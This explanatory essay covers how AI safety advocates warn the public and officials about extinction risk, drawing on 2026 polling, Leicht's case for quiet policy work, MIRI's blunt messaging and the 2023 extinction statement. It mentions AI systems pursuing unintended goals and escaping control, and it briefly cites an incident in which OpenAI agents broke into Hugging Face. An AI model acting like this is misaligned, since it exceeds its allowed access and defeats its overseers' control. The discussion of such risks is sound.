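# How expert communities communicate AI risk to public and policy audiences

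## Who warns about AI risk, whom they address, and how success is measured

AI risk communication is the effort to warn people outside the field that AI could do serious harm, and to persuade them to respond. Researchers, company employees, philanthropists and activists have been doing this for about 25 years, mostly to a very small audience. Since 2023, newspapers, legislatures and voters have also been listening, and those giving the warnings disagree about whom to address and what to say. Some prefer to brief officials and specialists first. Others want to tell everybody, in plain words, that AI could kill them. A more cautious group would start with lost jobs and harm to children, and some critics object to AI specialists choosing the topic at all.

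In this debate, existential risk means the risk that humans go extinct or permanently lose control over the future. A financial crash caused by AI would not count, however bad, because people could recover from it. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human values. The worry that connects the two is that a system far more capable than its makers might pursue a goal they did not intend, and that they could not stop it. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the standard illustration, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

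### The people who warn

The AI safety community is made up of researchers, funders, forums and advocacy groups whose main concern is preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Some are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a center for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. But according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies now do much of the technical work, as do non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which can move faster than universities. Many of these researchers publish first on LessWrong, an online forum. Much of the non-profits' money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. The best known of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced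 AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the figure.

Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI make the most visible efforts to persuade, through open letters, protests and lobbying. They can speak more freely than company researchers. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications.

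### How the audience widened

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the field, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. His readers were mostly programmers and philosophers who found him online, some through his Harry Potter fan fiction. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

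Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wider readership, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 let ordinary people try an AI system for themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That May, the heads of leading laboratories were among those who signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

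Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in autumn 2026, and this time insiders set it off. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the mood in September as a "twilight zone" in which most people find AI only modestly useful, like a better search engine, while many of the people who build it fear that it could destroy humanity. A month later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the idea of AI escaping human control had moved from science fiction to a more pressing concern.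 By then company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump was resisting one for fear of losing ground to China.

### What a message can achieve

Advocates often say a message "worked" without saying what result they mean. They could mean at least six different results, and evidence that a message achieved one is weak evidence that it achieved the next.

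- Understanding: a person can explain what the speaker claims and why. Researchers check this with comprehension questions.
- Concern: a person worries about the harm described.
- Support: a person favors a particular policy when somebody asks.
- Salience: a person ranks the issue as important against other issues. This is separate from which side the person takes on it.
- Action: a person does something that costs time, money or a vote, such as writing to a representative.
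- Policy uptake: officials respond in some traceable way, from replying to a briefing to passing a law.

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but the steps don't have to happen in order. A minister can adopt a proposal after a private briefing that the public never hears about, and many people fear things they can't explain. Later items also tend to be more expensive to measure. A survey experiment can detect a change in concern or support within minutes of someone reading a paragraph. Laws take years and have many causes, so researchers can rarely trace one back to a message.

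The gap between support and salience is the easiest to overlook. A school nurse in Ohio might sincerely tell a pollster that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards. A month later, she votes for Congress. Her health premiums have gone up, the two candidates disagree about what to do, and neither has mentioned AI. She votes based on premiums, and would have voted the same way if she had opposed the standards. Her new representative can't learn her view on AI from her vote, and can ignore the subject without losing her vote.

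Climate campaigners have argued for years about voters who support their cause but do not prioritize it. Danielle Deiseroth, who used to run the progressive polling firm Data for Progress and wrote climate questions there, argues in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* (2026) that generic climate messages always test well but bring no political benefit, because voters do not treat climate as a salient issue. This is contested even for climate, since she was responding to researchers at UC Santa Barbara who had found that emphasizing it helps politicians modestly. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organization that steers people into careers on AI risk, sees the same problem with AI. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), he argues that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already want more caution, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". The poll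 he links to covers only US adults. He argues that politicians fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about, so a public that cared more would move them.

### Concern and salience in late 2026

Polling from the autumn supports the first half of Wiblin's claim, at least for the United States. Between 24 and 28 September, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

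Over almost the same days, Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults and asked more or less directly about extinction. Seventy-three percent were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But only 38% were "very" concerned, and it is easy to be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen. When made to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Support for rules was clearer, with 86% backing independent safety standards even if these slowed development. On pace, 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted to slow down.

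Less of the public's concern about AI is new than the autumn's headlines might suggest. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference about the size of the survey's margin of error. That survey came before the resignations, but Quinnipiac University Poll asked a similar question both before and after them. In the later poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, little changed since March. People's expectations for themselves seem to have held steady through a summer and early autumn of alarming news, although neither question was about extinction, where opinion may have changed more.

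Concern about AI risk also differs by party. In a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Far fewer people considered AI one of their most important voting issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote in the November midterm elections, letting them pick as many as they liked. EconoTimes reported in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) that 35% chose AI, far fewer than chose the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) or the war with Iran (64%). Since 86% support safety standards, at least 51% of adults would support them without counting AI among their most important issues, even if everyone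 who named AI also backed the standards. This is a rough floor because the two figures come from different polls a couple of weeks apart, but it still makes the Ohio nurse's position the typical one.

The 35% probably also overstates how much AI matters to voters, since respondents could name as many issues as they liked. Polls that force a choice leave less room for AI. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) ranked the economy, health care and the Iran war highest. The only part of the AI debate that registered in Gallup's survey was the construction of data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers,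 which 30% of registered voters rated as extremely important to their vote. That issue is as much a local dispute about land and electricity as a judgment about AI, so it would be a mistake to treat the 30% as evidence that voters prioritize extinction risk.

Senior congressional staff held a similar view months earlier. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey, asked them in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living was picked by 93%, and AI or data centers by 6%. The survey predates the autumn's warnings, and staff can misjudge voters, but their beliefs still matter because they advise the legislators who decide whether a bill is worth pursuing.

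Even voters who put AI first would have had trouble choosing a party on that issue. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job.

### The deficit model and the expectations gap

Many experts in technical subjects assume that the public disagrees with them because it lacks information. Science communication researchers call this assumption the deficit model. Critics coined the label, and few people have ever defended the model under that name. Still, a similar assumption appears throughout *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report by Britain's Royal Society that urged scientists to explain their work to the public. If the model is right, a communicator's job is mostly to explain the subject clearly and reach many people.

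The best-known case against the idea that more information will convince people comes from sheep farmers. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government banned the sale of sheep there. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks, but it lasted for years because the scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, and the hills were acid peat. Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), found that they understood the official advice. They distrusted it because the scientists had sounded certain, had been wrong, and had ignored what farmers knew about their own land and animals. Wynne argues that people judge an institution's record along with its message, so more information from the same source can leave them less convinced.

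Surveys give a more mixed picture. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and viewing science favorably. On a politically divided subject, that correlation can disappear. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,540 US adults and found that those who scored highest on science and numeracy were the most divided about climate change, along the lines of their cultural values, rather than the most worried. Both studies are correlational, and neither rules out that a good explanation changes some minds, but they count against expecting explanation alone to persuade the public.

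AI adds a complication because much of what specialists want to convey is a forecast. The most direct measurement of the gap between their expectations and the public's comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August 2026, it asked the public and its own staff mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff who responded. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

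A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. It also reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, which fits poorly with the deficit model. So the public was not missing an obvious fact about present systems. The groups also reasoned similarly about consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups disagreed about how far and how fast the technology would go, which the researchers attributed to different experience of it. Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of people who use AI at work said it cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

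Anthropic's employees are a poor stand-in for experts in general because they chose to work at a company whose business depends on rapid progress. They may also be wrong about 2030. The questions were about capability and the economy, so the 52-point gap does not measure a difference in fear. The public is more pessimistic than experts about some harms, including job losses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles surveys in which only 23% of the US public took a positive view of AI's effect on jobs, compared with 73% of AI experts. The surveys also found that 64% of Americans expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. Anyone warning the American public is mostly addressing people who expect less of AI than its builders do and already like it less.

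## The case for persuading officials and specialists first

If most voters already favor AI rules but vote on other issues, advocates could try to make them care more about AI. They could instead talk to the much smaller number of people who write the rules or advise on them, which is roughly what the AI safety community did for most of its history. Anton Leicht gives the fullest recent defense of this approach. His Carnegie Endowment profile describes him as a researcher on the political economy of AI who used to work in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU. He takes the risks of advanced AI seriously and wants some regulation, but he thinks a popular movement is a bad way to get it.

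### The fear of starting a race

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the AI safety field's early members wanted to work "as quietly as possible" to stop companies from building a dangerous system, because public or political attention might set off a race to build one. This older reason for discretion had little to do with legislation.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, explained how that could happen in the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). Someone who wants to convince a friend that AI could become enormously powerful and that building it in haste is dangerous starts with the first point, because it is easier to understand and the friend won't worry about haste without believing it. The friend may accept only that point, decide that the right people should build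 powerful AI before the wrong people do, and help them build it faster. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, but he gave no examples.

The usual example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Transformer, which opposes the quiet approach, concedes that the fear "wasn't paranoid", since the book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. The claim has some support. Musk recommended the book, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog in early 2015. That December, they and several others launched OpenAI, promising to develop AI safely.

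Musk has given a different account of why OpenAI was founded. Testifying in April 2026 in the trial over OpenAI's history, he said it essentially came out of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had accused him of favoring his own species over AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported his view that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. Musk had a stake in the case and was describing events from a decade earlier, so his testimony isn't conclusive evidence of his motives. But Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out, and a rival to Google might well have appeared without the book. The book probably strengthened a worry the founders had other reasons to hold.

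A bigger problem with the example is that the people who acted on the book by founding OpenAI were a handful of well-connected technologists and investors, not a frightened public. A discreet campaign would have approached the same people. Karnofsky also most feared this reaction among people in and around government, especially in national security, because he thought they cared so much about staying ahead of other countries. The fear of a race is therefore at least as strong a reason not to brief officials as not to tell the public. Karnofsky still asked communicators to explain the danger, in enough detail that a listener could defend the idea in an argument.

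The AI race has started and AI risk already has wide public attention, so the case for concentrating on officials can no longer rest on avoiding either. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024.

### Leicht's argument

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) argues that the AI safety community has two political assets, the credibility of its experts and a public that already leans toward regulation, and that a mass campaign would put both at risk.

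Protests can damage the field's credibility because few people have followed its arguments. Everyone else will judge it by whatever is most visible, and protests get more coverage than policy papers. Opponents can then blame researchers for a campaign's worst moments. Social scientists have found that an extreme group sometimes helps moderates by making them look reasonable, which they call the radical flank effect. Leicht accepts this, but says it only works if outsiders can tell the two groups apart. In AI safety, he expects outsiders to associate the groups with each other because they share funders.

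But experts who avoid protests get attacked too. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group that opposes online censorship, described AI safety specialists as "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use government ties and industry allies to make themselves overseers of the technology. One of its targets was METR, which tests AI models and bears little resemblance to a protest group. A single hostile article is weak evidence of what officials think, but its complaint was about experts' access to government and industry, and working discreetly makes that complaint easier to believe.

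Leicht's claim about public opinion is better supported. The American polls already described are consistent with it, and Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, reported from a six-country survey that citizens did not want AI innovation to proceed unchecked. Leicht argues that such support is valuable because politicians think it is genuine. His example is the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced opposition to the ban, and senators saw it as real grassroots anger. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one.

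He says a politician who sees 5,000 people in an anti-AI movement takes them as a sign of what many more people might think, and isn't after those 5,000 votes. This is his answer to the objection that a vote counts the same whoever prompted it. If it turns out that a funder assembled the 5,000, they no longer indicate wider opinion, and officials may start to discount opposition that would have existed anyway.

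The Senate vote is an awkward example for Leicht because the ban was defeated in a loud public fight. His *Seductive Salience* (2026) addresses this by distinguishing between blocking a law and writing one. Nashville artists and people who feared extinction could all oppose the ban for their own reasons, but they disagree about what to pass instead. He argues that once an AI issue becomes salient, its fate depends more on the state of the economy and on which politicians have adopted it than on the merits of any proposal.

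### Why the details matter so much to him

Leicht's case depends on the claim that AI policy is unusually easy to get wrong. He argues that movements hold together around specific demands, and that their members tend to see a change of demand as a betrayal. But useful AI rules have to change often. Leicht's *A Moving Target* (2025) uses the EU's AI Act as an example. Its drafters first aimed at finished products, then added rules for general-purpose models, including thresholds for the computation used in training. Developers soon found that they could also make models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold misses. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths. Nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction that way, so the leaders of an AI movement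 would struggle to justify a change of course.

Leicht also thinks that a policy that is almost right can be worse than no policy. If a popular law made it very hard to release powerful models to the public, a company might keep its best models for internal use, where someone could still steal them or the company could lose control of them. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he described the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as this kind of internal failure.

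Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data center construction. Advocates of a pause generally agree that it needs an international treaty, because otherwise the chips, money and researchers would move to another country. But a treaty takes years, and politicians want something to show before the next primaries. Leicht expects them to pass the domestic halt and put off the treaty. He also warns that a coalition with too many causes would trade away the safety provisions first.

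Leicht's alternative is fairly modest. Governments would start with transparency rules, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They would then build up a supervised market for independent assessment of AI companies, and pass narrow laws to fix the problems the assessors found. Advocates would keep these subjects out of election campaigns for as long as possible, partly by using political spending to steer candidates toward other topics. On issues that are bound to draw public attention, such as lost jobs, they would draft sensible proposals early and get them to the politicians most likely to need them. Leicht does not object to public groups with a narrow constituency, and he praises Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation about child sexual abuse material.

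Persuading officials and specialists first openly delays the public's say, and Leicht writes that the democratic objection "keeps me up, too". He answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term and let voters judge the result. He asks for quiet at least in the run-up to the next presidential election.

### The objection that silence leaves a vacuum

Critics reply that others will speak publicly even if the expert community does not. Transformer argues that the community's preference for working behind the scenes created a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals are now filling. As an example of lobbying, it cites Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on US elections) backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, which had reported raising more than $75 million by April 2026.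 As an example of a radicalized individual, it cites the man arrested that month after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Leicht's attitude was "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" common in AI safety. McCoy argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that take part will shape what it passes. If a community stays out of politics, McCoy says, its concerns "will be left out."

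The attack on Altman's house is poor evidence for this. According to these reports, the suspect already knew the extinction arguments and had found a public campaign group, so silence had not kept him uninformed. Transformer responds that political organizing gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect. That is plausible, but one arrest can't confirm or refute it.

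The lobbying evidence is better, and it has changed since the spring. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the super PAC had reported no new donations in the quarter before the midterms, while AI safety PACs had become a major source of money. The Argument's explanation is that Fairshake, a similar operation for the cryptocurrency industry, succeeded because most voters weren't paying attention to cryptocurrency, whereas they are beginning to care about AI. If so, money buys the most influence on subjects that voters ignore, and the industry would have benefited from keeping AI out of public attention. Leicht could fairly answer that well-funded professionals, rather than a mass movement, did much to fill the vacuum.

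Leicht responds to the worry about lobbying by arguing that companies should compromise early, because those that refuse modest rules now risk much harsher ones later. He rejects the comparison with small charities fighting tobacco companies, because AI safety groups have money, connections in Washington and the prospect of public anger on their side. But his argument relies on the campaigners he wants to restrain, since a company that expected the public to stay calm would have little reason to compromise. He partly concedes this in *Seductive Salience*, where he advises using populism as "a forcing function for pre-political compromise".

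Perhaps more importantly, he also conceded to Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between the few people who think they are on the inside and the rest of the world. He is wary of simplifying existential risk for listeners who lack the background to contribute, and admits, "I don't have a solution to it". The gap is a reason to leave detailed policy to specialists for now. But specialists won't close it by talking mainly to officials and each other, so the same reason will still apply in ten years.

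### What legislators and the public would have to be like

Leicht is right only if officials are willing to act on a problem that few voters will reward them for solving. He sees signs that some are. He told ChinaTalk that good safety policy needs only "technocratic, policymaker-level awareness". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had become closely involved without pressure from a popular movement, because of the hacking abilities of new models. In Bessent's case, worried banks had contacted the Treasury.

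The result was not very precise, however. Leicht's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said the administration had publicly committed to doing nothing and then intervened in an "incredibly intrusive" way. Leicht thought its rules suited cyberattacks but made little sense for engineered pathogens. So officials can get the details wrong even when there is little public attention or pressure. Leicht blames a lack of expertise and preparation in government, which is a good argument for briefing officials sooner.

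Specialists also need policies to propose when they meet policymakers. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht admitted that if the US government asked him for the ideal AI policy, he "would not be able to give a very strong response". He added that politicians are reluctant to take up an enormous problem that comes with tiny solutions. His later plan partly answers this, though its first step is still mostly transparency. *Troubling translation* (Meyer, 2025) found in two case studies that reaching policymakers depends on relationships as well as simpler wording.

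The record so far is discouraging, by Leicht's own account. Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) looked back on almost two years of expert advocacy after ChatGPT and judged that the political opening had been too small for the advocates' ambitions. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), which he wrote with Singer, observed that President Trump was not interested in slowing AI development and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. A slowdown would require far more of a government than reporting rules do, so these obstacles don't rule out his smaller program.

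For this approach to work, public opinion would have to stay favorable without anyone cultivating it, which looks likely enough from the polls. The public would also have to stay fairly inattentive, which is less certain. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) argued in April that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue among American voters, and that people who cared a lot about it no longer tended to be well informed about it. In October most voters still ranked other issues higher. But Leicht himself expected politicians to avoid the subject until the midterms and then feel they had to act in 2027. If he is right, advocates have only months to prepare.

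How much the delay matters depends on how likely one thinks disaster is. Leicht does not believe the world is heading for catastrophe by default, so he can accept building institutions step by step and correcting them along the way. He acknowledges that people who consider the odds of doom unbearably high will take any progress, however unreliable. They think it is worth using up expert credibility if there may be little time left to benefit from it.

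## The case for telling the public plainly that AI could cause extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It doubts that they will take such a drastic step until people have heard, in plain words, what it thinks will happen otherwise. ControlAI agrees. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the risk of extinction and calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, makes only part of this case. In its best-known message, it warns of extinction but does not call for a halt to AI development, and it also wants action on harms that AI already causes.

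### Why they prefer to be blunt

Advocates of speaking plainly think audiences can tell when a speaker is holding something back. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, wrote that several people had advised the institute to be more diplomatic. It declined because it thought the public was numb to ordinary political speech and plenty of other groups already offered a "watered-down version of the message". MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that a speaker who sounds ashamed of a belief encourages listeners to treat it as shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests, urged to speak their minds, went no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe people out, and that this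 could start in as little as three years.

Soares's other evidence is the early reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised the book strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who liked the book in private would not yet endorse it publicly. It is also unclear how much bluntness contributed to the warm responses. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argued that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares partly agreed, but said staff there had been receptive since the summer of 2023.

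People may not take even a plain statement seriously if its tone is wrong. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that Hubinger had reported this like "a fun little factoid". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that AI would end normal life for his readers within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg had the opposite complaint about this estimate, which Shlegeris surrounded with paragraphs of dry qualifiers.

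Advocates of bluntness also expect it to produce stronger laws. Duleba expected the usual bargaining to weaken any bill meant to prevent extinction, unless legislators understood that failure would kill their own children. Soares's example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction openly. After the veto, one of them concluded that the bill should have been milder, while Soares concluded the opposite. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were saying that AI regulation would mean losing to China or protecting big technology companies, which Soares took as a sign that they had not understood the danger. He thought the bill encouraged this, because listeners notice something "fishy" when a bill asks for annual safety reports, which people who really feared extinction would hardly ask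 for.

Soares undersells the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. More importantly, when a commenter asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger version, Soares recalled having thought that it would be less likely to pass but better for the wider conversation. He thinks a blunt bill that fails can be worth more than a mild one that might pass. That makes sense only if there is time for another attempt, which is in tension with the belief that time is short.

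The argument from consent holds whether or not the message works. MIRI's *Take Action* compares AI developers to an engineer who is very unsure whether a bridge will hold but sends vehicles over it anyway. Superintelligence would affect everyone, so everyone has a right to weigh in, and people can't agree to a risk they have never heard of. This is an equally good reason to tell the public about extinction and to tell them that specialists disagree, because people who heard only from MIRI couldn't give informed consent or refusal either. For example, Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, called the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing", although he takes AI-caused cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

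The remaining argument is that each expert who keeps quiet makes it harder for others to speak. Leahy and Gabe made it most harshly, in a forum post aimed at the AI safety community. They wrote that many insiders privately wanted AI progress to stop but publicly supported milder policies, which made the few who did call for a stop look like a fringe. They called this lying. When some insiders said they had to stay within the Overton window, the range of views people can voice without seeming extreme, Leahy and Gabe replied that "YOU ARE the Overton window". A commenter objected that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. That is fair if the campaigner admits to wanting $20 when asked, but Leahy and Gabe complained that most people they asked fumbled their answers.

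If advocates of plain warnings are right, a few respected people speaking up could lead many more to do the same. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026), ControlAI's lead in Canada, calls this a "preference cascade", in which people who have hidden a view discover that others share it and start voicing it too.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The clearest attempt to start such a cascade was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. It calls for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble says that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*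 (Roose, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their fears only in private.

The statement is 22 words long. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted experts who disagreed about the details to be able to sign it, and that a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The Future of Life Institute's letter two months earlier had asked for a six-month pause and attracted few signatures from the leading laboratories. The statement made no specific request, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Its brevity also helped with the press. Roose's article and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) both printed the whole sentence, so readers saw exactly what the experts had agreed to.

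The statement's comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war were shrewd because readers had just lived through a pandemic and governments already cooperate against both dangers. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks used COVID-19 to argue for preparing early and nuclear weapons to argue that countries can work together. But the statement compares the risks only as priorities, not by how likely they are, and campaigners have stretched it. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and ControlAI says on its home page that experts call it "on par with nuclear war". MIRI's 2026 campaign site lists the statement first among its evidence that AI "will very likely kill everyone", although signing the statement did not mean agreeing with that claim.

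The names probably did more to persuade people than the wording. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, and the press release grouped the most notable by credentials, listing the two most cited computer scientists, people who wrote the standard AI textbooks, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, which made the warning harder to dismiss as a Western worry. The organizers first showed the text to a few famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely, and laboratory employees signed later. Meta's leaders did not sign. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had not signed at launch.

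The company heads were useful signatories because they were warning about their own products. But their involvement also made the warning easier to criticize. Wennerberg notes that the technology writer Paris Marx considers apocalyptic scenarios science fiction that hypes AI companies' products.

The statement leaves out how AI could cause extinction, how likely that is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it. It doesn't mention AI companies, so their leaders could sign without promising to change anything. The press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future, so the news was who agreed with them. One signatory, commenting on the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, reported showing the text and selected names in almost every talk to officials and business leaders, and judged the effect large and positive. That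 is one speaker's impression, but it shows how insiders have used the statement as a credential that lets them raise the subject.

A warning that makes no request can leave people unsure how to respond. When Coxon's resignation post spread in September 2026, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do (*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

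### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI spent about two decades on technical research to make superintelligence safe. By 2022 its co-founder Yudkowsky had given up hope that this would succeed. On 1 April that year he announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" in a post that was ostensibly a joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The institute began addressing the public in 2023, with a TED talk and an article in TIME that called for a shutdown. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

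Policymakers and their staff were still MIRI's main audience. Some of them lacked the background to check its claims, so MIRI also wanted to reach the people who advise them. It wanted to reach the public because elected politicians try to please their constituents. MIRI agrees with Leicht that briefing officials is important, but it wants to tell them something much more alarming and have voters repeat it. In 2024 it chose not to invest in protests, but it now asks visitors to its website to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge.

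Its largest effort so far has been the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is blunter than the book, which limits its claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and argues that people can still prevent it. Yudkowsky accepted that the title might put some readers off, but he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds".

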